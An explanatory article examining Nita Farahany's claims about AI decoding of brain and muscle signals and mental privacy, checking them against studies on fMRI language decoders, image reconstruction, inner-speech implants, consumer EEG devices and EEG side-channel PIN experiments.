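# Nita Farahany on AI decoding of brain data and mental privacy

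## Farahany's argument and how AI decodes brain signals

Nita Farahany is a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University who studies how neuroscience, genomics and AI affect people's rights. Her Duke faculty page, *Nita A. Farahany*, lists degrees in genetics, biology, law and philosophy, and service on the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues from 2010 to 2017. In her 2023 book, *The Battle for Your Brain*, she argues that devices that record brain activity will soon be ordinary consumer goods, that AI makes the recordings far more revealing, and that the law should protect the mind before the devices spread.

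Much of this turns on a technical matter: what a brain recording contains, and how much the software adds to it.

### What the sensors record

Neurons give off tiny electrical discharges. A single discharge is far too faint to detect outside the head, but when hundreds of thousands of neurons fire together, electrodes on the scalp can pick up the summed voltage. This method, electroencephalography (EEG), is the most common in consumer devices. It tracks the timing of brain activity very well. In Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*, Marcello Ienca, a neuroethicist at the Technical University of Munich, points out that EEG can show small voltage changes within hundreds of milliseconds of a person perceiving something. EEG is poor at showing where activity occurs, because the skull blurs the signal and each electrode records many neurons at once.

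The number of electrodes matters too. In March 2023, on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, Farahany contrasted the clinical cap with earbuds, headphones and stick-on tattoos worn behind the ear. A technician sets the cap's 128 electrodes in gel one by one. The other devices have 2 to 30 dry electrodes and sit a little differently on every wearer.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen near active neurons. It can locate activity to within a few millimetres, but the signal lags by several seconds, so one measurement combines the responses to several spoken words. It also needs a scanner that fills a room, so people can't wear it at work.

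Electrodes implanted in or on the brain track rapid changes in the activity of small groups of neurons, but only in the patch of brain they touch. A patient can carry an implant all day, but getting one requires surgery. In *The Last Fortress*, the book's opening chapter (Macmillan), Farahany expects implants to be far more powerful than any existing wearable and able to decode thoughts and imagery in real time, which she considers well beyond consumer EEG.

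Surface electromyography (sEMG) measures the electrical activity of muscles. To move a finger, the motor cortex sends a signal down the spinal cord, motor neurons pass it on, and the muscle's electrical response is strong enough for a wristband to detect. The book describes a demonstration by CTRL-labs, the company behind the best-known band, in which a player makes a cartoon dinosaur jump by pressing a key, then finds that it still jumps without the key press because the command still reaches the forearm. sEMG is therefore precise about intended hand movements, and anybody can wear it. Farahany counts such bands as neurotechnology, but Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, note that Meta's wristband does not decode brain signals directly. This difference matters because the band cannot detect a thought that sends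 no signal to the forearm.

### Detecting and decoding

In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2024), a Judicature interview with the retired judge Paul Grimm, Farahany distinguishes two things that people tend to confuse: how reliably a device detects brain activity, and how well the software then connects that activity with what the person is thinking or feeling.

EEG has traditionally struggled with detection, since nods, twitches and blinks register on the same electrodes as brain activity. Farahany says it has improved recently because algorithms no longer discard these signals as noise. They learn to recognise a blink, for example, and use it as evidence. That surely helps, but it also means that some of a headset's information about a drowsy driver comes from the driver's eyelids. This may make no difference to the driver's privacy, but it makes the headset's results considerably weaker evidence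 that it reads the brain.

Decoding has improved partly because of brain foundation models, which are large AI models trained on many people's recordings before being adapted to particular tasks. Researchers used to train a separate decoder for each dataset and task. Now, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues explain, they can take thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings, hide stretches of the signal, and train a model to fill in the gaps. A model that does this well has learned patterns common to many brains, and researchers can then use a small number of labelled examples to adapt it to identify sleep stages, epilepsy or emotion. BrainLM was trained in this way on 6,700 hours of fMRI. BrainWave was trained on more than 40,000 hours of electrical recordings, some from the scalp and some from inside the skull.

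The difficulty of decoding depends on what is being decoded. Tiredness and stress are general states that last for minutes, and the decoder only has to choose among a handful of labels. A specific thought, such as that the boss's presentation was dreadful, is one of a practically unlimited number of possible sentences. Cursor control falls in between, because the wearer's intention is specific but the decoder has only four options. In TED's *Can AI read your mind?* (2024), Farahany says that most devices are already pretty good at working out whether a wearer wants a cursor to go up, down, left or right.

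Farahany told Judicature that consumer EEG was already "very reliable" at detecting states such as fatigue and relaxation, and that words and images were harder. In a 2025 paper, Bhattacharjee, Farahany and colleagues are more cautious even about detecting such states. They write that wellness headsets give only rough estimates of stress or focus, and that muscle movements and outside noise easily disrupt them. The later description seems safer to rely on.

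### Autocomplete for the mind

Farahany says generative AI makes it possible to turn a weak brain signal into a whole sentence. She explains how in *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*, a Recorded Future News interview from about autumn 2025, when Meta had just introduced its wristband. A language model trained on an enormous body of text can predict that the most likely next word after "close the" is "door" or "window". The decoder therefore needs to translate only some of the brain signals, and the model predicts the rest, "like a very powerful autocomplete for your mind".

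She leaves it at that, but Bayes' rule gives the idea an exact form:

P(words given recording) is proportional to P(recording given words) × P(words)

The last factor, the prior, is how likely the words are before anyone looks at the brain. A language model supplies it. The factor before it, the likelihood, is how probable this particular recording would be if the person really had those words in mind, and it is the only place where the brain enters. To get the answer, one multiplies the two for each candidate and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. (Many decoders are neural networks that never compute the two factors separately, but the same trade-off applies to them.)

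Suppose the decoder has already established "close the" and is choosing among three words. All the numbers here are invented.

| Next word | Language model's prior | Likelihood of the recording | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| window | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| deal | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The language model favours "door" over "window" by 2 to 1. The brain recording favours "window" by 2.5 to 1, which is just enough to change the decoder's output from "door" to "window".

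Suppose an electrode has slipped and the recording carries no information. The likelihood is then the same for every word, so it cancels out and leaves the prior: door 0.6, window 0.3, deal 0.1. The decoder still prints "close the door", which is fluent and may even be correct, but none of it came from the person's brain activity. Fluent text therefore doesn't prove that the decoder read a thought. To test this, an experimenter has to compare the decoder's output with what the same decoder produces from a mismatched or empty recording.

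A stronger language model does not straightforwardly fix this. If the recording from the table is combined with a more confident prior of 0.9 for "door", 0.08 for "window" and 0.02 for "deal", the result for "door" rises to about 0.8, and the decoder chooses it even though the brain signal favored another word. More confident predictions improve the output on average, because people mostly think predictable things, but they make it worse for unpredictable thoughts, which are often the ones people would most want to keep private.

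Farahany told Judicature that a predictive system trained on everything Stephen Hawking wrote would continue "black" as "black hole", whereas one tuned to her might predict the television series "Black Mirror". Such tuning would speed up communication for someone who cannot speak, but the extra information comes from the person's past writing and viewing, which a company could hold without any brain sensor. She also reasoned that, since a startlingly accurate fMRI study using spoken stories had relied on the early model GPT-1, decoders with GPT-4 should be far better. She is partly right, because researchers also use language models to predict how a brain will respond to given words, so a better model can improve the likelihood as well as the prior, but no language model can restore information that the sensor failed to record.

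### The argument in four steps

Farahany's case for acting early goes like this:

1. **AI extracts more from weak signals.** Better algorithms already get more out of noisy EEG, and on Mindscape Farahany predicted that larger datasets, together with models trained on one person's brain activity, would keep raising the precision.
2. **Sensors enter ordinary devices.** A keyboard makes little sense with augmented-reality glasses, so manufacturers want another way for people to give commands. Meta bought CTRL-labs in 2019 for somewhere between $500 million and $1 billion. Farahany told Recorded Future News that she expects the sensors to be optional at first and unavoidable by the second or third generation, much as nobody can now buy an Apple Watch without a heart-rate sensor.
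3. **People sign access away.** Most companies selling neurotechnology treat use of the product as agreement to their terms, according to her Judicature interview, and people who gave up reams of data to keep in touch on Facebook will probably give up brain data to type without a keyboard. What they give up may also be more than they realise. In the book she compares a stored recording to a diary that you lend to a friend for the sake of one passage, and that the friend photocopies whole.
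4. **Protection must therefore come first.** Speaking to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a long-form interview podcast, in December 2023, Farahany placed society in the moment before the technology goes to scale. She wants to change the default now, through a right she calls cognitive liberty, so that companies and governments have to justify each exception.

The forecast about devices is the most speculative part of Farahany's argument. It depends on augmented-reality glasses catching on, and on brain or muscle signals working better than voice and touch for controlling them. Farahany concedes that companies could build other business models, and that Meta has so far kept the wristband's data on the device, though she adds that this is a term of service and could quickly change.

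The claim about consent is better supported, since the history of the web offers many examples of it. Farahany also answers readers who would happily click "agree" and have nothing to hide. She told TED about teaching a class of Duke undergraduates in which almost everyone shared their phone's location with all their friends, sometimes hundreds of people. Once enough people share, anyone who refuses looks odd, and a private space can disappear through individually reasonable choices without anyone deciding that it should.

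Farahany's argument does not depend on AI being able to read minds. An employer who learns only that a worker was bored at three o'clock has learned something the worker chose not to say. The inference doesn't have to be right, either. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, observes that mental privacy may be under threat either because brain data do support conclusions about the mind or because somebody makes decisions in the belief that they do. A manager who trusts a decoder's "close the door" can act on it even if the electrode had slipped. Duke Today's *Nita Farahany Wants to Protect Our Brain Data* (2026) reports that students in Farahany's course examine the difference between collecting biometric data and using it to infer a mental state.

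### What Farahany does not claim

Headlines about Farahany's work tend to claim more than she does. She told Recorded Future News that she expects simple EEG sensors to make "a lot" of what people think decodable, and a lot more than emotions, but not every thought. In the 2025 paper, Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that, despite media hype, current systems cannot read arbitrary thoughts, or decode deep mental states without substantial cooperation and training from the user. In her book, Farahany cautions that brain data are not the same as thoughts and feelings. When 80,000 Hours asked her about brain-to-brain communication, she said she knew of no technology that captures a full thought, with the images and feelings that accompany the words.

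In the Judicature interview, Farahany said she had been careful to write in her book that "this isn't mind reading", but no longer thought this was true. She had changed her mind mainly because of the fMRI study, which she described as decoding whole sentences or paragraphs of what a person is thinking. This fits awkwardly with the 2025 paper, which cites a similar fMRI decoder as an example of the limits, since it needs hours of training data from each person and returns paraphrased guesses. The two are consistent if her interview remark was about where laboratory research is heading. The remark does not describe anything on sale, since she told TED a few months later that wearables could not yet decode continuous language.

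Farahany declines to say when wearables might do this. She told Recorded Future News that whenever somebody says a capability is five or ten years away, a leap in AI makes them take it back within months. That is a fair reason to distrust confident timelines, and AI's record since then has hardly weakened it. But her point is about software, and wearables are also limited by the skull and by their few dry electrodes, which shift when the wearer moves. A better model could guess more plausibly at what the electrodes miss, but it would still be guessing, as with the "door" that came from an empty recording.

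## Decoding words and images from scanners and implants

A May 2023 study from the University of Texas at Austin led Farahany to drop the phrase "this isn't mind reading." Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and two colleagues had built what UT Austin's *Dr. Alex Huth and colleagues publish in Nature Neuroscience* describes as a non-invasive decoder of continuous language. The decoder had to produce the words itself, whereas earlier scanner studies had picked out what somebody was hearing from a list of options.

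### The story decoder

Three people each spent 16 hours in an fMRI scanner listening to podcasts such as The Moth and Modern Love. The researchers used the scans to build a model for each person that predicts how their brain will respond to any given words.

Decoding then works by trial and error. A language model, GPT-1, generates several possible continuations of the text. The response model predicts the scanner recording for each one, and the software keeps the candidates whose predictions are closest to the actual recording, as Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* explains. GPT-1 supplies the prior in the formula given earlier, and the response model supplies the likelihood. Because fMRI is slow, each scan blends several words together, but the software can check whether a whole phrase would have produced that blend without separating the words.

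Discover magazine's *Can AI Read Your Mind?* (2023) prints a sample of the decoder's output. The participant heard a narrator say "Leave me alone, I don't need your help", then heard that Adam disappears and the narrator cleans up alone, crying. In the decoded version, a woman says "I told you to leave me alone", a man storms off, and the narrator starts to cry. The decoder preserved the quarrel, the exit and the crying, but it omitted Adam's name and the offer of help and attributed the narrator's line to somebody else. It regularly made errors with pronouns and proper names.

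The decoder also worked, less accurately, on stories that participants only imagined telling, and even on short silent films, which supplied no words. According to Huth, this is because the decoder picks up meaning, which is similar in the brain whether a person hears the word "dog", thinks of a dog or sees one.

### Was it 80% accurate?

In her 80,000 Hours interview, Farahany said the researchers had decoded whole paragraphs of what people were imagining or thinking at a rate "like 80%-plus", and called it "pretty serious mind reading". The summary at the top of the interview gives this as "80%+ accuracy on decoding whole paragraphs of what a person was thinking".

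The decoder got far fewer words right than the four in five that a listener would naturally take this to mean. The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words one would have to replace, delete or insert to turn the decoded text into the real text, divided by the number of words in the real text. In notes on the preprint, the researcher Andy Matuschak gives the rate as 92 to 94%, or roughly 1,700 errors for the test story of 1,839 words.

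Matuschak also calls this measure misleading for a decoder that captures gist. Suppose the person heard "we were busy" and the decoder produced "we had a lot of work", which is a good paraphrase. Only "we" matches, so correcting the rest takes two replacements and three deletions. Dividing those five changes by the three words the person heard gives an error rate of 167%.

According to an editor's note in the transcript, the 80% figure comes from BERTScore, which uses a language model to judge whether two texts share a meaning. This is a fairer test of paraphrase, but a BERTScore of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of anything was correct. Unrelated English passages already score well above zero, so the number means little without the score the same decoder would get from an empty recording. The decoder did even better on word error rate, according to the note, but someone seems to have mistaken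 an error rate of over 90% for a success rate. The BERTScore also comes from decoding a story that participants heard, whereas Farahany was talking about imagining and thinking.

Discover adds to the confusion by reporting a figure in the same range, saying that the decoder did better than chance 70 to 80% of the time. This is the share of the story on which the decoder beat chance by any margin, however small, so it doesn't mean that the decoder got 70 to 80% of the story right.

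Huth's own description, "really good paraphrases", is more useful than any of the percentages, provided one remembers that some of the paraphrases were bad.

### Cooperation, and Farahany's reply

The Austin team also tested whether somebody could abuse the decoder. It needs long training on each individual, so it could extract nothing useful from a person who had not cooperated. Even a person who had completed the training could defeat it later by doing mental arithmetic or listing animals. Huth told Discover that the output then "kind of turned to gobbledygook". Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans* reported that the method worked only if people wanted it to. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought there was "likely a very long way to go" before people needed to worry about scanners detecting their thoughts.

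Farahany's answer, in the same Discover article, was that coercion is a lesser threat than people voluntarily signing away access to their thoughts.

This seems right, but the experiments only deal with an interrogator facing an unwilling subject. Someone who wants to write messages by thinking them would gladly do the training, and the same training would make that person decodable at other times. Mental arithmetic and listing animals are poor defences here too, because nobody can keep them up through an eight-hour shift, and they only help people who know when the decoder is running and have nothing else to think about.

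But her reply needs a device that people would wear, and the 2023 study offers less evidence for one than she suggested. Farahany told 80,000 Hours that the researchers had also got "a really high degree of accuracy" for functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood oxygen with light and can fit in a hat. In fact, they had blurred their fMRI data to the resolution of fNIRS, and decoding still worked, but less well. That result is encouraging for a wearable decoder, but blurring doesn't reproduce the problems that hair and head movement cause for a real fNIRS device.

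When a language model builds the sentences itself, it is also hard to tell how much of a sentence came from the person. Tomoyasu Horikawa, of NTT Communication Science Laboratories in Japan, later took a different approach for this reason. Horikawa had a language model turn the captions of more than 2,000 videos into numerical "meaning signatures", then trained a decoder on six people's scans to find the brain activity that went with each signature. Huth, by then at Berkeley, told Scientific American that the method predicts what a person is looking at "with a lot of detail". But the participants were watching videos, so the study is closer to image reconstruction than to reading an inner monologue.

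### Turning scans into pictures

Most systems that reconstruct images from fMRI use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from visual noise and removes it step by step, guided by a description of what the picture should contain. These systems derive that description from the brain scan instead of the usual typed text.

*Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025) guides the image generator in two ways. It predicts semantic features from the scan, such as the kind of object present, which steer the generator towards the right content. It also predicts structural features, which produce a coarse layout for the generator to start from. With semantic features alone, the generator might produce a convincing baseball player on the wrong side of the picture.

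The system's other main idea is to group voxels, the tiny cubes of brain tissue that make up a scan, by what they respond to. According to Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, some voxels respond to edges or textures and others to categories such as faces and bodies. The same picture produces different patterns in different people, so the researchers sort everyone's voxels into 128 shared groups. The system can then match a new person's voxels to groups it has already learned.

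A team at Israel's Weizmann Institute developed Brain-IT. With one hour of scans from a new person, it performs about as well as earlier methods did with 40 hours. A conference poster by Beliy and colleagues reports faithful image reconstructions from 15 minutes of scans. With full data, Brain-IT beat the competing methods on seven of eight measures, averaged over four people.

The news reached the general press in autumn 2026. In the Hebrew article *Weizmann Researchers Reconstruct Images from Brain Activity*, Avi Blizovsky (2026) explains that the "one hour" is used to adapt a system already trained on other people. An hour would not be enough to build the whole system. The underlying data come from eight volunteers who looked at thousands of pictures in a scanner, and the researchers supplement these measurements with a companion model's predicted brain responses to extra pictures. The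 underlying problem, as Bhattacharjee, Farahany and colleagues note in their 2025 paper, is that recordings matched to what a person was seeing are scarce.

### How much of the picture comes from the brain

A sharp picture doesn't prove that the decoding is accurate, just as a fluent sentence doesn't, because a good image generator will produce a sharp picture from almost any guidance. One useful check is to test the decoding without the generator. Iyer, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, trained a system that can either draw the picture a person saw or pick it from 50 candidates without drawing anything. Picking doesn't involve the generator, so any success there comes from the scan.

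They wanted to speed up earlier pipelines, which took hours or days, and theirs returned results while the participant was still in the scanner. The one new participant was the paper's lead author, who provided an hour of training data and came back for a second session. They used a 3-tesla scanner, a type found in tens of thousands of hospitals and universities, whereas much of the earlier work needed rarer 7-tesla machines.

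| Analysis of the 3-tesla scans | Delay | Correct picture chosen from 50 | Reconstruction matched in two-way test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, three viewings averaged | 1 day | 90% | 75% |
| Offline, one viewing | 1 day | 76% | 72% |
| At the end of a scanning run | 2.7 minutes | 66% | 65% |
| Slower real-time | 36 seconds | 58% | 64% |
| Fastest real-time | 14.5 seconds | 36% | 63% |
| Chance | | 2% | 50% |

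The third column shows that the scan carries a lot of information about the picture, since even the fastest version chose correctly 18 times as often as it would by chance. The results are much less impressive in the last column, which gives how often a reconstruction resembles the picture the person saw more closely than a mismatched pair resemble each other, judged by features from the image-recognition model CLIP.

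The offline analysis of one viewing chose correctly from 50 pictures 76% of the time. By a rough calculation, it would choose correctly between two pictures about 88% of the time, even if all its misses were random guesses. The reconstructions scored 72% on two-way choices. The two tests use different features, so the exact difference is unreliable, but it suggests that some of the information in the scan is lost in making the picture, and that the generator fills in plausible content instead. For anyone worried about privacy, the test with 50 candidates may be the better guide to what a scan reveals.

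The test pictures also came from the same large photo collection as most of the training pictures, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the system would work on something unlike those photographs.

Farahany told 80,000 Hours that fMRI studies had decoded images people were dreaming or imagining. Iyer and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed imagined pictures, but their own participant was looking at a screen, as were the people in the Brain-IT experiments. Blizovsky writes that reconstructing dreams remains a direction for future research, and that fast-changing scenes are hard to reconstruct because they change faster than fMRI can measure.

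### Inner speech from an implant

Implants avoid the scanner's slowness but require surgery. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, worked with four people who had electrode arrays in the motor cortex. All had lost intelligible speech, three to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and one to a stroke. Existing speech implants decode attempted speech, in which the user physically tries to say the words, and this is tiring. The researchers wanted to know whether imagining the words would be enough, and whether an implant might pick up words that the user never meant to say.

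Imagining a word produced a pattern of brain activity similar to that of attempting to say it, but weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech therefore did better than chance on imagined sentences. This may be the paper's most important result for privacy, because it means an implant can pick up inner speech even though nobody designed it to.

The team then decoded imagined sentences in real time, using a decoder trained on earlier recordings of attempted speech and up to an hour of inner speech. With a vocabulary of 50 words, three participants had word error rates between 14 and 33%. With 125,000 words, the rates for two participants were between 26 and 54%. The 26% error rate is the source of the figure "up to 74% accuracy", and the worst rate corresponds to 46% accuracy. These rates measure exact words, so even the worst result is far better than the Austin decoder's. But the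 participants were deliberately imagining sentences that the researchers had shown them.

To test whether they could decode unprompted inner speech, the researchers set tasks that people tend to solve by talking to themselves. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she was waiting to move, the decoder could tell the directions apart at all three positions in the sequence. It failed when she had only one arrow to remember and when she had to copy a line drawing using the same kinds of movement, so it probably wasn't just detecting plans to move her hand. Her results also became stronger when the researchers told her to memorise the arrows verbally. A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only once the movement began.

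The second participant and a third counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder's numbers tended to rise as they counted. The researchers used a language model that treated each number independently of its neighbours, so the upward trend had to come from the recording. An ordinary language model could have produced a rising count by autocomplete alone.

Open-ended thinking was harder to decode. When participants were asked to think about, say, a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but the sentences were "largely gibberish with occasional plausible phrases". The researchers chose not to publish them because they couldn't tell whether the output reflected what anyone had been thinking.

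Farahany told NPR that brains become "more transparent" as this research advances. The arrow and counting tasks support this, since the recordings captured some private words that no one had asked for. How far this transparency extends is uncertain. Kunz and colleagues suggest that decoding may only ever reach thoughts that people put into definite words, such as a remembered list or a song lyric, and people differ in how much of their thinking takes that form.

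The researchers also tested two safeguards. For implants that decode attempted speech, they trained a decoder on inner speech labelled as silence. It produced no output during imagined sentences and still decoded attempted ones, though the researchers have so far shown this only on stored recordings. For implants that decode inner speech, they added a password, so the system produces nothing until the user imagines a chosen keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system was 98.75% accurate at detecting whether she had imagined the keyword.

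Both safeguards look promising for preventing accidents, such as an implant speaking a private remark aloud, but they offer much less protection against whoever controls the software. The system has to keep analysing inner speech while it is "locked" in order to detect the keyword. A decoder trained to treat inner speech as silence no longer protects its user if someone runs a different decoder on the same recordings.

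### Which limits have loosened

By late 2026, the largest drop had been in training time, at least for decoding pictures. *Brain-IT* cut it from 40 hours to one or less, and *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) proposes a method that needs no training on the new person. This weakens one of the reassurances from 2023, because a decoder that needs 16 hours of training on a person is much harder to use on someone unwilling than one that needs 15 minutes or none.

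Cooperation still matters during the scan. Iyer's participant had to keep his eyes on a small red dot and press a button after every picture, and anybody can spoil an fMRI scan by moving their head. The implant results depended less on cooperation in one respect. The participants had consented to the study, but the decoder picked up some self-talk that they had not agreed to produce.

Decoding words and images still largely requires a scanner or surgery. Common hospital scanners can now do what once took rare ones, but they still fill a room. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) reports decoding individual words from 723 people using EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. MEG gave better results than EEG, but it needs laboratory equipment, while EEG fits in a headset.

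## What headsets, earbuds and wristbands can reveal

By late 2026, anyone could buy an EEG device for no more than the price of a good phone. In *I tested the Muse Sleep Headband*, Jones (2026) spent a week with the $474 Muse S Athena, which tracks brain activity during sleep and is designed to help the wearer fall asleep. *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift* (White, 2026) describes the Neurable One, noise-cancelling headphones with 12 EEG sensors that monitor focus and fatigue. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, counted 153 companies making consumer neurotechnology and 118 making medical devices. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports in its advisory *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) that devices reading brain and muscle signals now ship at commercial scale.

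Farahany predicts that neural sensors will stop being optional. She told Recorded Future News that they will become the only way to operate an augmented- or virtual-reality headset, and perhaps eventually any computer. For now, people buy EEG products because they want to track their brains, but a large company could change that quickly. In 2023, Apple patented a design for earphones with EEG sensors, according to Scientific American.

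### Meta's wristband

The device that best fits the forecast is Meta's wristband, which the company sells as a way to control other devices. The band picks up muscle signals, as Farahany's own 2025 paper states, and doesn't record the brain. In the Recorded Future News interview, though, she praised Meta for having "decided to keep brain data on devices", and described Mark Zuckerberg typing 45 to 50 words a minute with the band "just by thinking about typing or having the tiniest movement". Of those two explanations, only the one about movement is accurate.

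An EEG headset records whatever signals reach the scalp, including signs of drowsiness and reactions that the wearer never meant to express. A wristband mostly records commands to the muscles, so someone who dislikes their boss's presentation can keep that opinion private while wearing one, as long as they don't start typing it.

The band still carries risks. Like a keyboard, a band used for writing handles everything people write, including messages they delete instead of sending. Shaky or hesitant movements might also hint at tiredness or illness. Keeping the data on the device controls only who holds the recording. Farahany told Scientific American in 2025 that she had come to worry more about what happens on the device than about what happens to data that leave it, because AI built into an interface could steer its user.

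The band also complicates Farahany's prediction that neural interfaces will become unavoidable. If muscle sensing turns out to be the best way to control a pair of glasses, her prediction could come true without most people ever wearing a brain sensor.

### What EEG can pick out

For devices that do record the brain, EEG generally works best on brain activity that lasts or repeats. The brain's response to a single picture or word is a few millionths of a volt, and it is mixed with larger signals from blinks, jaw muscles and nearby mains wiring. The standard remedy is to average repeated recordings of the response. If the noise varies randomly from moment to moment, averaging n recordings shrinks it by a factor of √n, so a hundred repetitions make it ten times smaller.

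Scientific American lists alertness, focus, tiredness and anxiety as states visible to EEG. These are all broad states, because a headset can average its noisy signal over the minutes that tiredness lasts but can record a passing thought only once. Sleep is probably the best case, because clinicians define its stages largely by their EEG patterns, and a company can check its headband against an expert's scoring. There is no equally good standard for focus, so a focus score is harder to verify, however steady it looks in the app.

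Averaging also fails when the noise isn't random. If a person blinks at every startling picture, the signal from the blinks stays in the average. In a laboratory, researchers can add electrodes around the eye and discard the affected recordings, but people wearing headphones on a commuter train can't be expected to sit still. Ramses Alcaide, Neurable's chief executive, told Scientific American that AI has fixed much of this, and that "EEG doesn't suck as much as it used to". He has a commercial interest in saying so because Neurable sells the headphones, but the claim is easier to believe because it is modest.

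### Foundation models and thought-to-text

Brain foundation models are trained on many people's recordings to fill in hidden stretches of the signal. They should help most with the differences between people, because a model that has already learned the general patterns of EEG only has to adjust to what is different about a new wearer, such as the effect of a thick skull or a loose headband.

However, a model trained to fill gaps in a signal can improve by learning anything predictable in it, including the shape of a blink or interference from mains electricity. Good gap-filling therefore doesn't guarantee good decoding, and the model has to be tested on people and tasks that weren't in its training data.

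Companies have made confident claims anyway. In June 2025 Muse advertised "expert-level sleep staging" from a model trained on what it called the world's largest EEG dataset, and compared the work to what GPTs had done for language. Maryam Shanechi of the University of Southern California, who builds such models for implants, is more cautious. "It's not magic," she told Scientific American, explaining that the training data limit what a model can decode and are hard to get.

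An open competition is now testing how well such models generalise. Aristimunha (2026), in *Tracks & Data*, sets out its four tasks: matching EEG to pictures, decoding commands for a brain-computer interface, detecting the onset of sleep, and inferring hand poses from muscle signals. In the picture task, an entry scores when the right picture is among its top five choices from a gallery. The test images don't overlap with the training images, which is sensible because a model can't succeed by memorising a fixed catalogue. The tasks also give some idea of where the field stands, since even in the picture task the model chooses from a list, and none of the four requires the model to produce text.

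The best evidence for getting words from EEG is still the 2025 study by d'Ascoli and colleagues, in which laboratory MEG did better. Other groups hope more data will help. Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans* reports that Conduit, a San Francisco start-up, recorded about 10,000 hours from thousands of people in six months to train thought-to-text models. That is at most about five hours each, compared with the 16 hours that each participant gave the Austin team, so Conduit apparently hopes that recording more people can make up for fewer hours from each.

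A decoder might work with a consumer headset, but neither the hours recorded nor a fluent sample of output would show that it is accurate. Convincing evidence would be that it does much better with the right brain recording than with a mismatched one, when tested on sentences that were not in its training data and with only the few dry electrodes of a consumer headset.

### Did a gaming headset reveal PIN codes?

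Farahany's most alarming example of hacking came in an interview with Recorded Future News. She said researchers had embedded prompts that the conscious mind wouldn't see while someone played a video game with a neural headset, and had worked out the person's PIN code and address. Her account seems to combine two studies, neither of which found quite what she described.

The consumer headset example comes from a 2012 study, *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Martinovic, Davies and colleagues. They tested 28 students, who were not playing a game and could see all the prompts. Each student memorised a PIN for the study, and the researchers tried to recover only its first digit. Their first guess was right about 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The "address" was a zone on a map of about four square kilometres around the campus. The researchers'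 first guess at the zone was right for 30% of the students, who were helping by concentrating on the correct answer.

The researchers did much better with month of birth, identifying it almost 60% of the time against a chance rate of about 8%. But they picked out Barack Obama, then the US president, from eleven faces only about one time in five.

Martinovic and colleagues report that the leak reduced entropy, a measure of uncertainty, by roughly 15 to 40%. For a choice among ten digits, a 15% reduction leaves an attacker about as unsure as someone choosing among seven, and a 40% reduction is equivalent to choosing among four. On the generous assumption that all four digits of a PIN leaked as well as the first one did, the attacker's first guess at the whole code would be right about once in 625 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for blind guessing. The headset therefore leaks real information,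 but the attacker would still fail to steal money from most victims.

The unnoticed prompts come from a follow-up study. In *Using EEG-Based BCI Devices to Subliminally Probe for Private Information*, Frank, Hwu and colleagues (2013) hid very brief images in a Charlie Chaplin film and tested whether EEG showed that viewers recognised a face. Their software was correct for 18 of 27 people, which reduced uncertainty by 20.8%. It performed about as well on viewers who noticed nothing odd as on those who noticed something. But the experiment used a laboratory system with 64 gelled electrodes, and the face was again Obama's. The researchers did not try to recover a PIN or an address.

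A later study, *Side-channel attacks against the human brain* (Lange, Massart and colleagues, 2018), used real PINs. The researchers asked eight people for the code they used most, then used a laboratory cap to try to tell it apart from five random ones. They could extract partial information with confidence, but recovering a full PIN remained hard because there are 10,000 possible codes and a wrong one may also mean something to the person.

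EEG can reveal hints about what a person recognises without the person noticing, but nobody in these studies read a PIN directly from a player's brain activity. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) more carefully refers to "proxies for users' PIN numbers". The experiments are old, and a modern decoder would probably do better. As Martinovic and colleagues pointed out, users, manufacturers and attackers all want the cleanest possible signal, so every improvement to the product also helps attackers.

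### Workers' politics and personal traits

Farahany also told Recorded Future News of reports that Chinese workers who had to wear EEG headsets were shown communist messaging, and that their reactions gave the state "powerful evidence" against them. She named no employer, date or publication. In her Scientific American essay *Wearable Brain Devices Will Challenge Our Mental Privacy*, she makes two other claims about China, neither involving politics. She writes that train drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai line wear brain sensors throughout the working day, and that some employees have reportedly been sent home over poor brain readings.

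Monitoring a driver for fatigue is plausible, since fatigue is among the things EEG detects best. The political claim needs much better evidence than an unnamed report, and it requires more of the technology. The PIN studies relied on a bump in voltage roughly 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, which indicates that the picture matters to the viewer but not whether the viewer approves of it. A loyal party member and a dissident might both react strongly to a slogan, and a bored worker of either persuasion might not react at all. An official could still punish people based on such a reading, and the dissident would have no good way to contest it.

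The third claim is about traits. Magee and colleagues write that researchers have used EEG, eye-tracking and heart-rate data to predict sexual orientation, personality, drug use and mental health conditions "with remarkable accuracy". The passage gives no figures, and two of the works it cites give weak support for such a strong phrase. The one on personality, by Hoppe and colleagues, used eye movements during everyday behaviour, so it supports the paper's wider point that other sensors can be revealing but isn't evidence about brain recordings. The one on drug use, by Liu and colleagues, is a systematic review of resting EEG in substance use and in abstinence after chronic use. Such a review can show that users and non-users differ on average, but this falls far short of showing that EEG can identify the user in a particular office.

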